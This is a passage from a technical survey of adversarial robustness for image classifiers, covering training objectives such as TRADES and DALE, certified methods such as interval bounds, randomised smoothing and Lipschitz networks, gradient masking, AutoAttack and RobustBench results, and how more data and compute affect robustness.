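| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| MART | 78.9% | 49.8% |
| DALE, ceiling 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
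| DALE, ceiling 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, ceiling 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| DALE, fixed weight 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| DALE, fixed weight 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

Robey and colleagues conclude that the strong results depend on adjusting the multiplier, but their results only partly support this. A fixed weight of 0.1 gave higher clean and robust accuracy than the adjusted multiplier with a ceiling of 0.5. Compared with a ceiling of 0.8, it gave better clean accuracy and came within 0.6 points on robust accuracy. Much of DALE's advantage over TRADES may therefore come from its noisy attack. The multiplier's clearer benefit is that the developer chooses a limit with a direct meaning. A hand-set weight can behave unpredictably. For example, raising the fixed weight on the clean loss from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered even the clean accuracy.

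### What the attack should maximise

TRADES, MART and the constrained form all have the attacker maximise a smooth stand-in for the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In their 2023 paper on non-zero-sum training, Robey and colleagues argue that using a stand-in is sound for the defender but not for the attacker. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is never smaller than the classification error, so minimising it forces the error down, but maximising it need not raise the error, as the earlier three-class example showed.

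They propose that the attacker maximise the lead of a wrong class over the correct one:

max over j ≠ y and δ in B(x, ε) of [ f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ) ],

where f_j is the model's score for class j before it converts scores into probabilities. If the maximum is positive, the attacker has found an adversarial example. If it is negative, none exists. In the three-class example, the perturbation with the higher cross-entropy leaves the best rival 0.29 behind the correct class, while the other puts a rival 0.20 ahead, so the new attack chooses the one that causes an error. With only two classes the objection disappears, because cross-entropy then rises exactly when the rival's lead does.

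The BETA attack runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the result in which the wrong class leads the correct one by the most. The weight update still minimises cross-entropy at that point, so the attacker and the defender now have different objectives. BETA needs nine searches per CIFAR-10 image and would need 999 for a task with 1,000 classes. As with plain adversarial training, the guarantee holds only if each search finds the true maximum.

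The wide-network results above give a rough estimate of how much the stand-in loss matters in testing. Two of the attacks took 100 PGD steps, one maximising cross-entropy and the other a margin loss by Carlini and Wagner. Accuracy was lower under the margin loss than under cross-entropy, by 1.6 points for plain adversarial training (54.2% against 55.8%) and by 3.3 points for MART. A cross-entropy attack thus overstates the robustness of some training methods more than others.

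BETA's benefit for training is less clear. Robey and colleagues report that BETA matches AutoAttack as an attack on leading robust CIFAR-10 models, but that training with it gives robustness only comparable to that of standard methods. They also report that BETA training avoids robust overfitting, and suggest that the stand-in loss in standard adversarial training causes this overfitting. AWP is evidence that the loss isn't the whole explanation, since it keeps the cross-entropy attack and still removes most of the overfitting.

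### Penalties on the slope

The search for perturbations is the expensive part of all these methods. A gradient penalty avoids it by making the loss flat at each training image:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)‖² ].

For very small changes, the loss is almost linear in the input, so a small gradient means that no such change can raise the loss much. A Jacobian penalty applies the same idea to the model's outputs. The Jacobian is the table of rates at which each class score changes with each input value, 10 by 3,072 numbers for CIFAR-10. With either penalty, the software computes the gradient or Jacobian at the clean image and then differentiates its size with respect to the weights, so the training step doesn't include an attack.

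The slope at one point may reveal little about the loss a short distance away. Suppose that the loss along some direction is 0.1 + 1,000t², where t is the distance from the image. The slope at the image is zero, so the penalty is also zero. But at t = 8/255 the loss is 1.08, and the probability of the correct class has fallen from 90% to 34%. In a ReLU network, the slope can also change abruptly at a kink just beyond the point where training measured it.

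A model can reduce the input-gradient penalty without becoming more robust. If a two-class logistic model has a margin of 1 on some image, multiplying all its weights by 10 raises the margin to 10, makes the model almost certain, and shrinks the input gradient of the loss by a factor of nearly 600. But the decision boundary doesn't move, so exactly the same perturbations change the answer. A Jacobian penalty on the raw scores would penalize this change, because the slopes of those scores grow tenfold.

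Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with one gradient penalty, and it had 95.3% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Their ordinary network had the same clean accuracy, so the penalty was probably too weak to change much, and the result is weak evidence about stronger versions. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* is more favourable about the wider family, which includes penalties on curvature and on departures from local linearity. It reports that these methods train fast and reach robustness comparable to, but no better than, that of adversarial training.

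Curvature and local-linearity penalties both address the weakness in the example. A curvature penalty accounts for the 1,000t² term that the slope misses. A local-linearity penalty requires searching the perturbation set for the point where the loss departs most from a straight-line prediction, and the gradient penalty was meant to avoid that kind of search. Lipschitz bounds built into the network's layers instead limit the slope everywhere, so they cover the whole neighbourhood and can support a proof of robustness.

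### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly adds to the older objectives. *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) keeps the TRADES loss and adds a term for adversarial examples saved from earlier passes through the data. In the paper's two-dimensional toy problem, a network adapted to its newest adversarial examples and started to misclassify those from the previous pass. The added term penalises divergence between the model's predictions on the clean image and on each saved example, with more weight where the model gives the correct class a low probability. It requires storage but no extra attack steps. The paper reports that adding the term to TRADES improves both clean and robust accuracy.

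In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) change the architecture as well as the loss. Their module, A3, makes a weakened and a strengthened copy of the network's intermediate values by rescaling each channel by a different factor. During training, one added loss term applies when the weakened copy does worse under attack than the strengthened one. Another pulls the weakened copy's scores under attack towards its scores on the clean image and away from the strengthened copy's scores. At test time the network uses only the weakened copy.

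Adding A3 to plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.1% to 58.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.7 points. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose less, from 44.3% to 47.3%. Gonçalves and colleagues chose smooth operations to avoid gradient masking, which had undermined an earlier defence that kept only the strongest activations. But the gap between accuracy under the two attacks grew from 4.8 points to 11.4, so much of the improvement under PGD probably arose because adversarial examples became harder for the attack to find.

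Two older modules in the same comparison, CAS and CIFS, raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by 0.9 and 2.2 points but lowered it under AutoAttack by 0.9 and 0.6 points. The baseline in this comparison scored 49.1% under 20-step PGD, 3.7 points below the best result for plain adversarial training on a similar ResNet-18 in the AWP experiments. Stopping training at a better time might therefore have produced part of the gain without a new module.

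## Which training methods come with a proof?

All the robust accuracies so far come from attacks, and a failed attack proves only that one search found no adversarial example. With whole-number colour values from 0 to 255, a limit of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The number of possible altered images therefore has about 3,780 digits. A 20-step PGD attack tests 20 of these images, and the network may misclassify any of the others.

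A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in the allowed set changes the model's answer for a given input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack, which can differ widely. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 using PGD with a perturbation limit of 2/255. The network classified 73.3% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, but verification software given up to ten minutes per image proved robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500.

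The other 72 points may still be real, because an image can be safe even when no proof has been found. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that exact verification of a ReLU network is NP-complete. All known exact methods can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Certified training is meant to produce networks for which the proof is easy to find.

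### Carrying an interval through the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two scores:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), cat = h₁, dog = h₂ + 0.7.

For the input x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.5, the cat score is 1.1 and the dog score is 0.8, so the cat score is higher by 0.3. An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.1 can put x₁ anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

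*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for a linear layer with weights W and constants b. If the incoming ranges have centres μ and radii r, the outgoing ones have

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Here x₁ + x₂ has centre 1.1 and radius 0.2, so it lies between 0.9 and 1.3. The difference x₁ − x₂ has centre 0.1 and the same radius, so it lies between −0.1 and 0.3. Applying the ReLU to both ends turns the second range into 0 to 0.3. The cat score is therefore at least 0.9 and the dog score at most 1.0. Cat's lead is at least −0.1, which proves nothing.

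In fact, no attack within the limit succeeds. The lowest possible lead is 0.1, when x₂ is 0.4. The interval bound is too pessimistic because it treats the hidden units as independent. It combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ to be 0.5, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 0.7, even though x₁ can't be both. If the attacker's limit is only 0.05, the interval bound gives a lead of at least 0.1, so the proof succeeds.

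To train with the interval bound, the software calculates the ordinary loss from the lowest lead it can guarantee. For two classes, this loss is ln(1 + e^(−lead)). In the example, the clean loss is 0.55, the true highest loss is 0.64, and the interval bound gives 0.74. Training on the interval bound lowers a value that the true loss can't exceed, whereas PGD training lowers an estimate that may be below the true highest loss. With more classes, the software bounds the lead over each wrong class separately and uses all these leads to calculate the cross-entropy.

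The bound is a simple function of the weights, so backpropagation can differentiate it like any other loss. In the example, cutting the weight on x₁ from 1 to 0.8 in both hidden units would lower the bound. The guaranteed lead rises from −0.10 to −0.06, the true lowest lead stays at 0.10, and the clean lead falls from 0.30 to 0.28. This makes the network easier to certify but no more robust, and slightly weakens its clean prediction. In real networks, clean predictions weaken in the same way, but by more.

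Training on intervals at the full ε from the start is unstable. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the usual remedy, which is to raise ε gradually from zero, often while shifting weight from the clean loss to the interval loss. Newer methods also bring back the attack. MTL-IBP trains on

α · (interval loss) + (1 − α) · (PGD loss),

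and SABR finds an adversarial example with PGD and carries only a small box around it through the network. Neither loss is guaranteed to exceed the true highest loss, so the proof has to come after training, from a verifier that splits the problem into parts and bounds each one. In the example, cutting the range of x₁ into four equal parts raises the guaranteed lead to 0.05 in every part, which completes the proof.

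Such verification is slow. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1,585 hours for their SABR networks. A limit of 100 seconds cut these times to 208 and 227 hours and left the comparison between methods unchanged.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse

CROWN, a widely used method, can give tighter bounds than intervals. It limits each unit with straight lines instead of two fixed numbers, so the bounds can account for inputs that units share. In the example, h₂ never exceeds 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.075 within the perturbation set. Cat's lead is then at least 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.775, which is never below 0.05, so the proof succeeds without splitting.

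According to De Palma, training works best with the loosest bounds rather than tighter ones such as CROWN's, because the loosest change more smoothly as the weights change. When a unit's input may be negative or positive, CROWN uses one of two lines as the lower limit: zero if the range extends further below zero, and the input itself if it extends further above. If an update shifts the range from [−1, 0.99] to [−1, 1.01], the lower limit for that unit alone jumps from 0 to −1. Gradient descent relies on small steps having small effects, so jumps like this can send it the wrong way. With interval bounds, which are looser, the lower limit stays at zero.

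CROWN-IBP is a compromise that uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN for the output. It can move towards pure intervals during training, and how far it should move depends on ε. Kaulen and colleagues got the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by keeping much of the CROWN bound at ε = 2/255 and almost none at 8/255.

Bounds of either kind also restrict the choice of network. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certificates and security, reports that until very recently researchers could compute these bounds for few architectures, and that support for activation functions other than ReLU is new.

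### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's layers. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy, and returns the class that wins the most votes. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that no change with an L2 size below

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

can alter the winner. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning class, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so

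R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The proof uses the worst case, which is the network whose cat vote falls fastest among all those that label 90% of the original cloud "cat". That network has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the movement, 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, or 0.64, from the image. In this worst case, a shift of 0.3 lowers the cat vote to 75%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%.

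An L2 radius of 0.64 covers a change of nearly 3/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers a change of less than 0.5/255 to every value. This is why smoothing suits L2 limits much better than L-infinity limits.

Smoothing works with any network, but an ordinary one makes many mistakes on images with this much noise, and a split vote gives a small radius or none. Developers therefore train the network on noisy copies, usually with the same σ. The guarantee applies only to the vote, and the network inside a smoothed classifier may be just as easy to fool when it classifies a single image. In the MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on random noise gave almost no protection. More noise makes larger radii possible but also hides more of the image. Developers can also help the network by cleaning the noisy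 copies with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026, *LipNeXt*).

Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the software estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower limit. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses typical settings of 0.5 for the noise, 10,000 samples per image and a 0.1% risk of error. If 9,000 of these samples vote "cat", the certified radius is about 0.61, compared with 0.64 if p_A were known to be exactly 0.9. If all 10,000 vote "cat", the radius is 1.60. Ten times as many samples would raise this maximum only to about 1.91.

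The sampling makes certification slow. *RRISE* (2026) puts the computation for certifying 50,000 ImageNet images, with up to 100,000 samples each, at over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image. Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% risk of a false certificate unacceptable where security is critical. That seems too strict as a general rule, since this risk is known and adjustable, while an accuracy measured by attacking the model can be wrong by an unknown amount. The computation is harder to avoid, because the sampling must be repeated for every new input.

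### Networks with a built-in limit

A network is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance never moves its list of scores by more than L times that distance. When L is known, running the network once on an input gives a certificate for that input.

Suppose L is 1, distances are in the L2 norm, and the top two scores are 2.1 and 1.4. To change the answer, an attacker has to close a gap of 0.7. The smallest movement of the scores that does this lowers the top one by 0.35 and raises the other by 0.35, a distance of √(0.35² + 0.35²), or 0.495. The input has to move at least as far as the scores, so every change smaller than 0.495 leaves the answer alone. The general formula is

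R = (top score − second score) / (√2 · L).

Most ordinary networks have a finite L, but its exact value is hard to compute. Multiplying together each layer's limit gives an upper bound, which is usually far too high. If each of 20 layers can stretch a change by a factor of two, the product is about a million, and the certified radius in the example shrinks to less than one millionth.

Designers therefore build networks from layers that can't enlarge a change to their input. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do so, mostly with orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of any vector they multiply. The first adds a penalty to the loss, which makes the weights only approximately orthogonal. The second uses a formula to convert unrestricted parameters into a matrix that meets the limit exactly, but the formula must be evaluated at every training step. The third starts the optimiser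 from orthogonal weights and lets it move only between orthogonal matrices. Hu and colleagues used the third method for LipNeXt, which has up to two billion parameters.

The attention layers of transformers, the design behind language models, don't fit this scheme. They multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so the stretching has no upper limit. Modified attention layers do have a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt mixes information between neighbouring positions by shifting some channels sideways, which preserves lengths.

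A known L gives a valid certificate but not necessarily a useful one. If the top two scores are nearly equal, the radius is nearly zero. Training therefore uses a loss that rewards wide gaps, for example

max( 0, √2 · L · ε − gap ),

where the gap is the correct class's lead over its strongest rival. For a radius of 36/255, this loss is positive until the lead reaches 0.2. With L fixed, the network can't widen its leads just by scaling up its weights, so the decision boundary itself has to move away from the training images. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) finds that these networks cannot learn large gaps, and blames the limited range of functions they can represent.

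### How much can anyone certify?

De Palma made the most direct comparison between certified and adversarial training, using the same architecture for both. De Palma trained the certified networks on an interval bound mixed with an attack, and also trained them to match the internal features of an adversarially trained network. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, and ImageNet64 is a lower-resolution version of ImageNet. All perturbation limits are in the L-infinity norm.

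| Data and limit | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Certified | 43.9% | 32.3% | 27.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% |
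| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Certified | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Adversarial | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% |

The certified accuracies of the adversarially trained networks cover only the first 500 test images, and a sample that small can give misleading results. On ImageNet64, one of the certified networks scored 5.6% on those 500 images.

At 8/255, the certified network's true robust accuracy must lie between 35.1% and 36.4%. For the adversarially trained network, it could be anywhere from about zero to 41.6%. It is probably near the top of that range, since AutoAttack is a strong test, but nobody can show this. In exchange for the narrower range, the certified network gives up 23 points of clean accuracy and about five points of accuracy under attack. At 2/255, the losses are less than seven points and less than three points, respectively.

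Progress at 8/255 has nearly stopped. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* lists plain interval training as already reaching 35.3% certified accuracy and 48.9% clean accuracy. Newer methods have raised clean accuracy by about six points but have not improved certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion after tuning four methods in the same way. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at 8/255, because networks with a built-in L-infinity limit, such as SortNet, do better.

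Most published figures are also too high, because researchers in this field, including De Palma, commonly use the test images to choose their training settings. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10, and they concluded that earlier evaluations had substantially overestimated performance.

For L2 limits, LipNeXt gives the best recent results among deterministic certificates. Hu and colleagues report these certified accuracies, where the generated images come from a diffusion model and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes:

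| Data | Clean | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 + generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 + generated images | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |

The networks trained with generated images are also twice as large. Without the extra images, increasing the parameters from 64 to 256 million raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter version certifies 41.2% at 36/255. A second version, trained for a radius of 1, certifies 22.4% at that radius, and its clean accuracy is only 41.0%.

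Hu and colleagues don't test adversarially trained networks, but BRONet, an older Lipschitz network, can be roughly compared with them under L-infinity attacks. BRONet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 68.8% at 2/255 and 21.0% at 8/255, compared with 73.3% and 41.6% for De Palma's adversarially trained networks. The architectures differ, and perhaps the attacks do too, so only the gap at 8/255 is large enough to be informative. BRONet's Lipschitz limit applies to L2 changes, and an L-infinity change of 8/255 can have an L2 size of 1.74, about four times the largest radius in the table.

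### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate holds only for the stated norm and perturbation size. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many colour values by far more than 8/255, so none of the proofs above cover it, even though the picture looks the same to a person. The cropping and blurring that attackers used on phishing pages also fell outside any such limit.

A certificate establishes that a model's answer is stable within the limit, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Researchers can exclude such cases from certified accuracy because the test images are labelled. The operator of a deployed system can compute a radius for every new input but has no label to check the answer against, and a wrong answer can have a large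 radius.

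## How robust are the best models, and would more data and compute close the gap?

The top network on the main public leaderboard classifies 73.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack at a limit of 8/255. That is about twice what interval-based training can certify at the same limit. No proof supports the higher figure, and several defences with impressive published results had almost no robustness once someone attacked them properly.

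### How a model can hide its weakness

Gradient masking leaves adversarial examples in place but makes the input gradient, which PGD and similar attacks follow, useless for finding them.

Rounding is a simple way to hide useful gradients from an attack. For example, a defence might round each colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to an ordinary network. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to choose a direction. But a change of eight steps can move almost any value to a neighbouring multiple, so an attacker can still change the network's input substantially. The attacker can get around the zero gradient by applying the rounding when computing the network's output and ignoring it when computing the gradient.

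Some defences resize or crop each image at random, which gives a different gradient every time. Attackers respond by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

Extreme confidence can also hide the gradient, as it did when all the weights of the earlier logistic model grew tenfold. If they grow a hundredfold, a margin of 2 becomes 200, and the gradient is so small that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero.

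In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested nine defences from papers just accepted at ICLR, a leading conference. All nine were presented as able to withstand white-box attacks, but without proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and attacks built on the remedies above broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The other two both trained on adversarial examples, and one of them was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues.

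The three researchers also described symptoms of masking that anyone can check for. A single-step attack beats a multi-step one, an attacker without the gradient does better than one who has it, or an attacker with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails. Any of these results means that the search for adversarial examples is failing somewhere.

Developers of new defences then began to test them with adaptive attacks, which are designed against one particular defence. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Mądry re-tested thirteen more published defences, many of which their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks, and found a successful attack on every one. The developers had often aimed their attacks at the wrong part of the defence or stopped the search too early.

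### One attack for every model

Designing a good attack for each new defence takes time and skill, and the results are hard to compare. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein therefore put together AutoAttack in 2020. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail:

- a version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy and shortens its steps when progress stalls;
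- the same search with a different loss, aimed at one wrong class at a time;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It recolours random square patches and keeps the changes that help.

The second search uses a different loss, called the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form, it divides the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, this gives 2/4, or 0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives 200/400, which is still 0.5, so making a network overconfident by scaling up its scores doesn't change this loss. Square Attack guards against the other kinds of masking because it doesn't use gradients.

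*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its variety of attacks, its fixed settings and its automatic checks that each search has converged. Fixed settings matter because a developer who chooses the attack's step size can easily pick one that makes the defence look good. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and found large overestimates of robustness, often of more than ten percentage points.

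AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The paper describing it, *RobustBench* (2020), drew on more than 120 evaluations. Because a fixed attack can't adapt to every defence, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues restrict which models the leaderboard accepts. A model's input gradients must generally be nonzero, it must always give the same output for the same input, and it must not run an optimisation of its own while classifying. In the researchers' experience, defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and list the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated for each model.

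The choice of attack affects measured robustness even for a sound model. In a small demonstration by Croce and colleagues, an adversarially trained network classified 46 of 50 clean images correctly. It classified 29 correctly under a basic PGD attack, 27 under AutoAttack's cross-entropy search, and 26 under AutoAttack's search with the ratio loss.

The late-2020 leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* shows which defences are sound. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network has 44.0% robust accuracy, less than two percentage points below their own measurement with 20-step PGD. A defence that penalises curvature has 38.5%, and one that penalises departures from local linearity has 52.8%. k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the strongest activations, has 18.5%; it was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr's group attacked. Four other published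 defences have between 0% and 1.4%, although their clean accuracies are all around 90%.

The evidence suggests that AutoAttack misses few adversarial examples for accepted models. In five entries on the 2020 leaderboard, the developers' own attacks beat AutoAttack, but never by more than 0.06 points. BETA, the attack that searches separately for each wrong class, also matches AutoAttack on the leading networks. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), it did so in 30 steps, whereas AutoAttack runs for many more and restarts five times. Two attacks with different designs would be unlikely to agree so closely if either missed a large share of the adversarial examples.

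### The record, and a disputed claim to it

The largest network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained scored the 73.7% given at the start of this section, and it classifies 93.7% of clean images correctly. Out of 10,000 test images, it misclassifies 632 without any attack and about 2,000 more under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a higher record of 75.28%, for a method called MeanSparse.

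*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) inserts an operation before each activation function in a network that has already been adversarially trained. The operation replaces any intermediate value close to its channel's average with that average. Amini and colleagues argue that an attacker can exploit small variations around the average, which carry little information about the image. They report that adding the operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' network raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.05 points.

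Like rounding, the operation has a gradient of zero wherever it acts. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that it masks the gradient, and offer two further tests on a small ResNet-18 as evidence that the gain is real. With a moderate setting, accuracy under Square Attack rose from 57.4% to 60.3%. Accuracy also rose from 51.6% to 53.6% under an adaptive attack they designed, which steers the search away from values that the operation would overwrite. The adaptive attack doesn't compute the gradient as if the operation weren't there, which is the usual remedy for rounding.

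Croce and colleagues' own list of models, whose newest entries date from 2024, has lower figures for MeanSparse. In every category, it ranks below the network it was added to:

| Data and limit | Original network | With MeanSparse, by Amini and colleagues | With MeanSparse, by Croce and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
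| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

The list gives each model's lowest accuracy under any known attack, so a stronger attack probably lowered these figures. 73.71% is therefore the safer figure to treat as the record. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' network first on CIFAR-10.

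On ImageNet, the leader in Croce and colleagues' list is a transformer trained with a method called MIMIR, with 59.7% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 78.6% clean accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 on the same list has 76.5% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy has risen faster on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet leader is 21.5 points above the best network from 2020, while the CIFAR-10 record has risen by 7.8 points since October 2020. Most networks are well below the leaders. Bunzel puts the average robust accuracy at 53.4% for the 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard and 46.7% for the 30 ImageNet networks.

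### Why robustness needs more data

Even the strongest networks have much higher robust accuracy on their training images than on new ones. Amini and colleagues attacked a network near the top of the CIFAR-10 list with AutoAttack's cross-entropy search. Under this attack, the network classified 94.7% of the training images correctly, but only 73.5% of the test images. Without an attack, the difference was six points. So the network is large enough to fit its training images robustly, and most of its shortfall comes from failing to generalise to new ones.

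Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for this in 2018. They studied a simple model of data in which a classifier needs very few examples to learn to classify clean inputs but many more to do so robustly.

In an example with made-up numbers, each input has 3,072 values. Each value averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 4 added. A single value is weak evidence of the class, but all 3,072 together identify it almost perfectly. The learner uses a linear score. It flips the signs of training examples from the second class, then sets each weight to the average of the corresponding value over all training examples.

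With one training example, the weights are mostly noise. They still classify about 99.96% of new inputs correctly, because the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in a new input and largely cancels out. As in the earlier linear models, an attacker can choose changes that all push the score in the same direction, so every noisy weight adds to the shift. If each input value can change by up to 0.5, the score can shift by about 5,050, while the average score is about 3,070. Robust accuracy is therefore under 3%.

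With ten training examples, the noise in the weights shrinks by a factor of about three. The most an attacker can shift the score falls to about 2,010, while the average score stays the same. Robust accuracy rises to about 99.8%, which shows that a robust classifier exists but that one example is too few to learn it.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that in a model of this kind, where one example can be enough for clean accuracy, the number needed for robustness under an L-infinity limit grows roughly as the square root of the number of input values. This holds for every learning method, but it depends on the data. In a second model, where every value is either +1 or −1, a simple threshold removes most of the attacker's influence, and the extra examples are no longer necessary. Mądry and colleagues' network learned a similar shortcut on the black-and-white MNIST digits.

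The extra examples don't need human labels. In the made-up case, a classifier trained on a single labelled example is right 99.96% of the time when there is no attack, so it can label nine more inputs almost perfectly. Training on those nine as well provides the missing robustness. Yair Carmon and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2019 and applied the idea to CIFAR-10. They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, used it to label 500,000 similar photographs from the internet, and ran adversarial training on both sets. Their network reached 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.1% for the original TRADES network, which used only the labelled images.

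Generated images came next. Developers train a diffusion model on the CIFAR-10 training images and have it produce millions of new ones. Croce and colleagues' list includes four networks of the same design, WideResNet-70-16, that differ in their training images:

| Images besides CIFAR-10 | Year | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Unlabelled photographs | 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
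| Generated images | 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Images from a better generator | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Other training details also changed, so the images may not fully explain each difference. Generated images can match real photographs as training data, even though the generator learned from the same 50,000 training images that the classifier already had. This may be because a constant supply of new images prevents the classifier from memorising the ones it sees, which would reduce robust overfitting. But generalisation remains a problem, since the network above with 94.7% robust accuracy on training images and 73.5% on test images also trained on generated data.

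### How far scaling could go

If more images and larger networks both help, the record might reflect how much computation researchers have used. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with the largest study of its kind on CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million parameters, each on up to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generators, whose quality they measured by FID, a score that falls as the statistics of generated images get closer to those of real ones. FID ranged from 35.5 for the worst generator to 1.65 for the best. With rare exceptions, they used each image only once per network.

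They then fitted curves that predict the loss on attacked test images. The main one has the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

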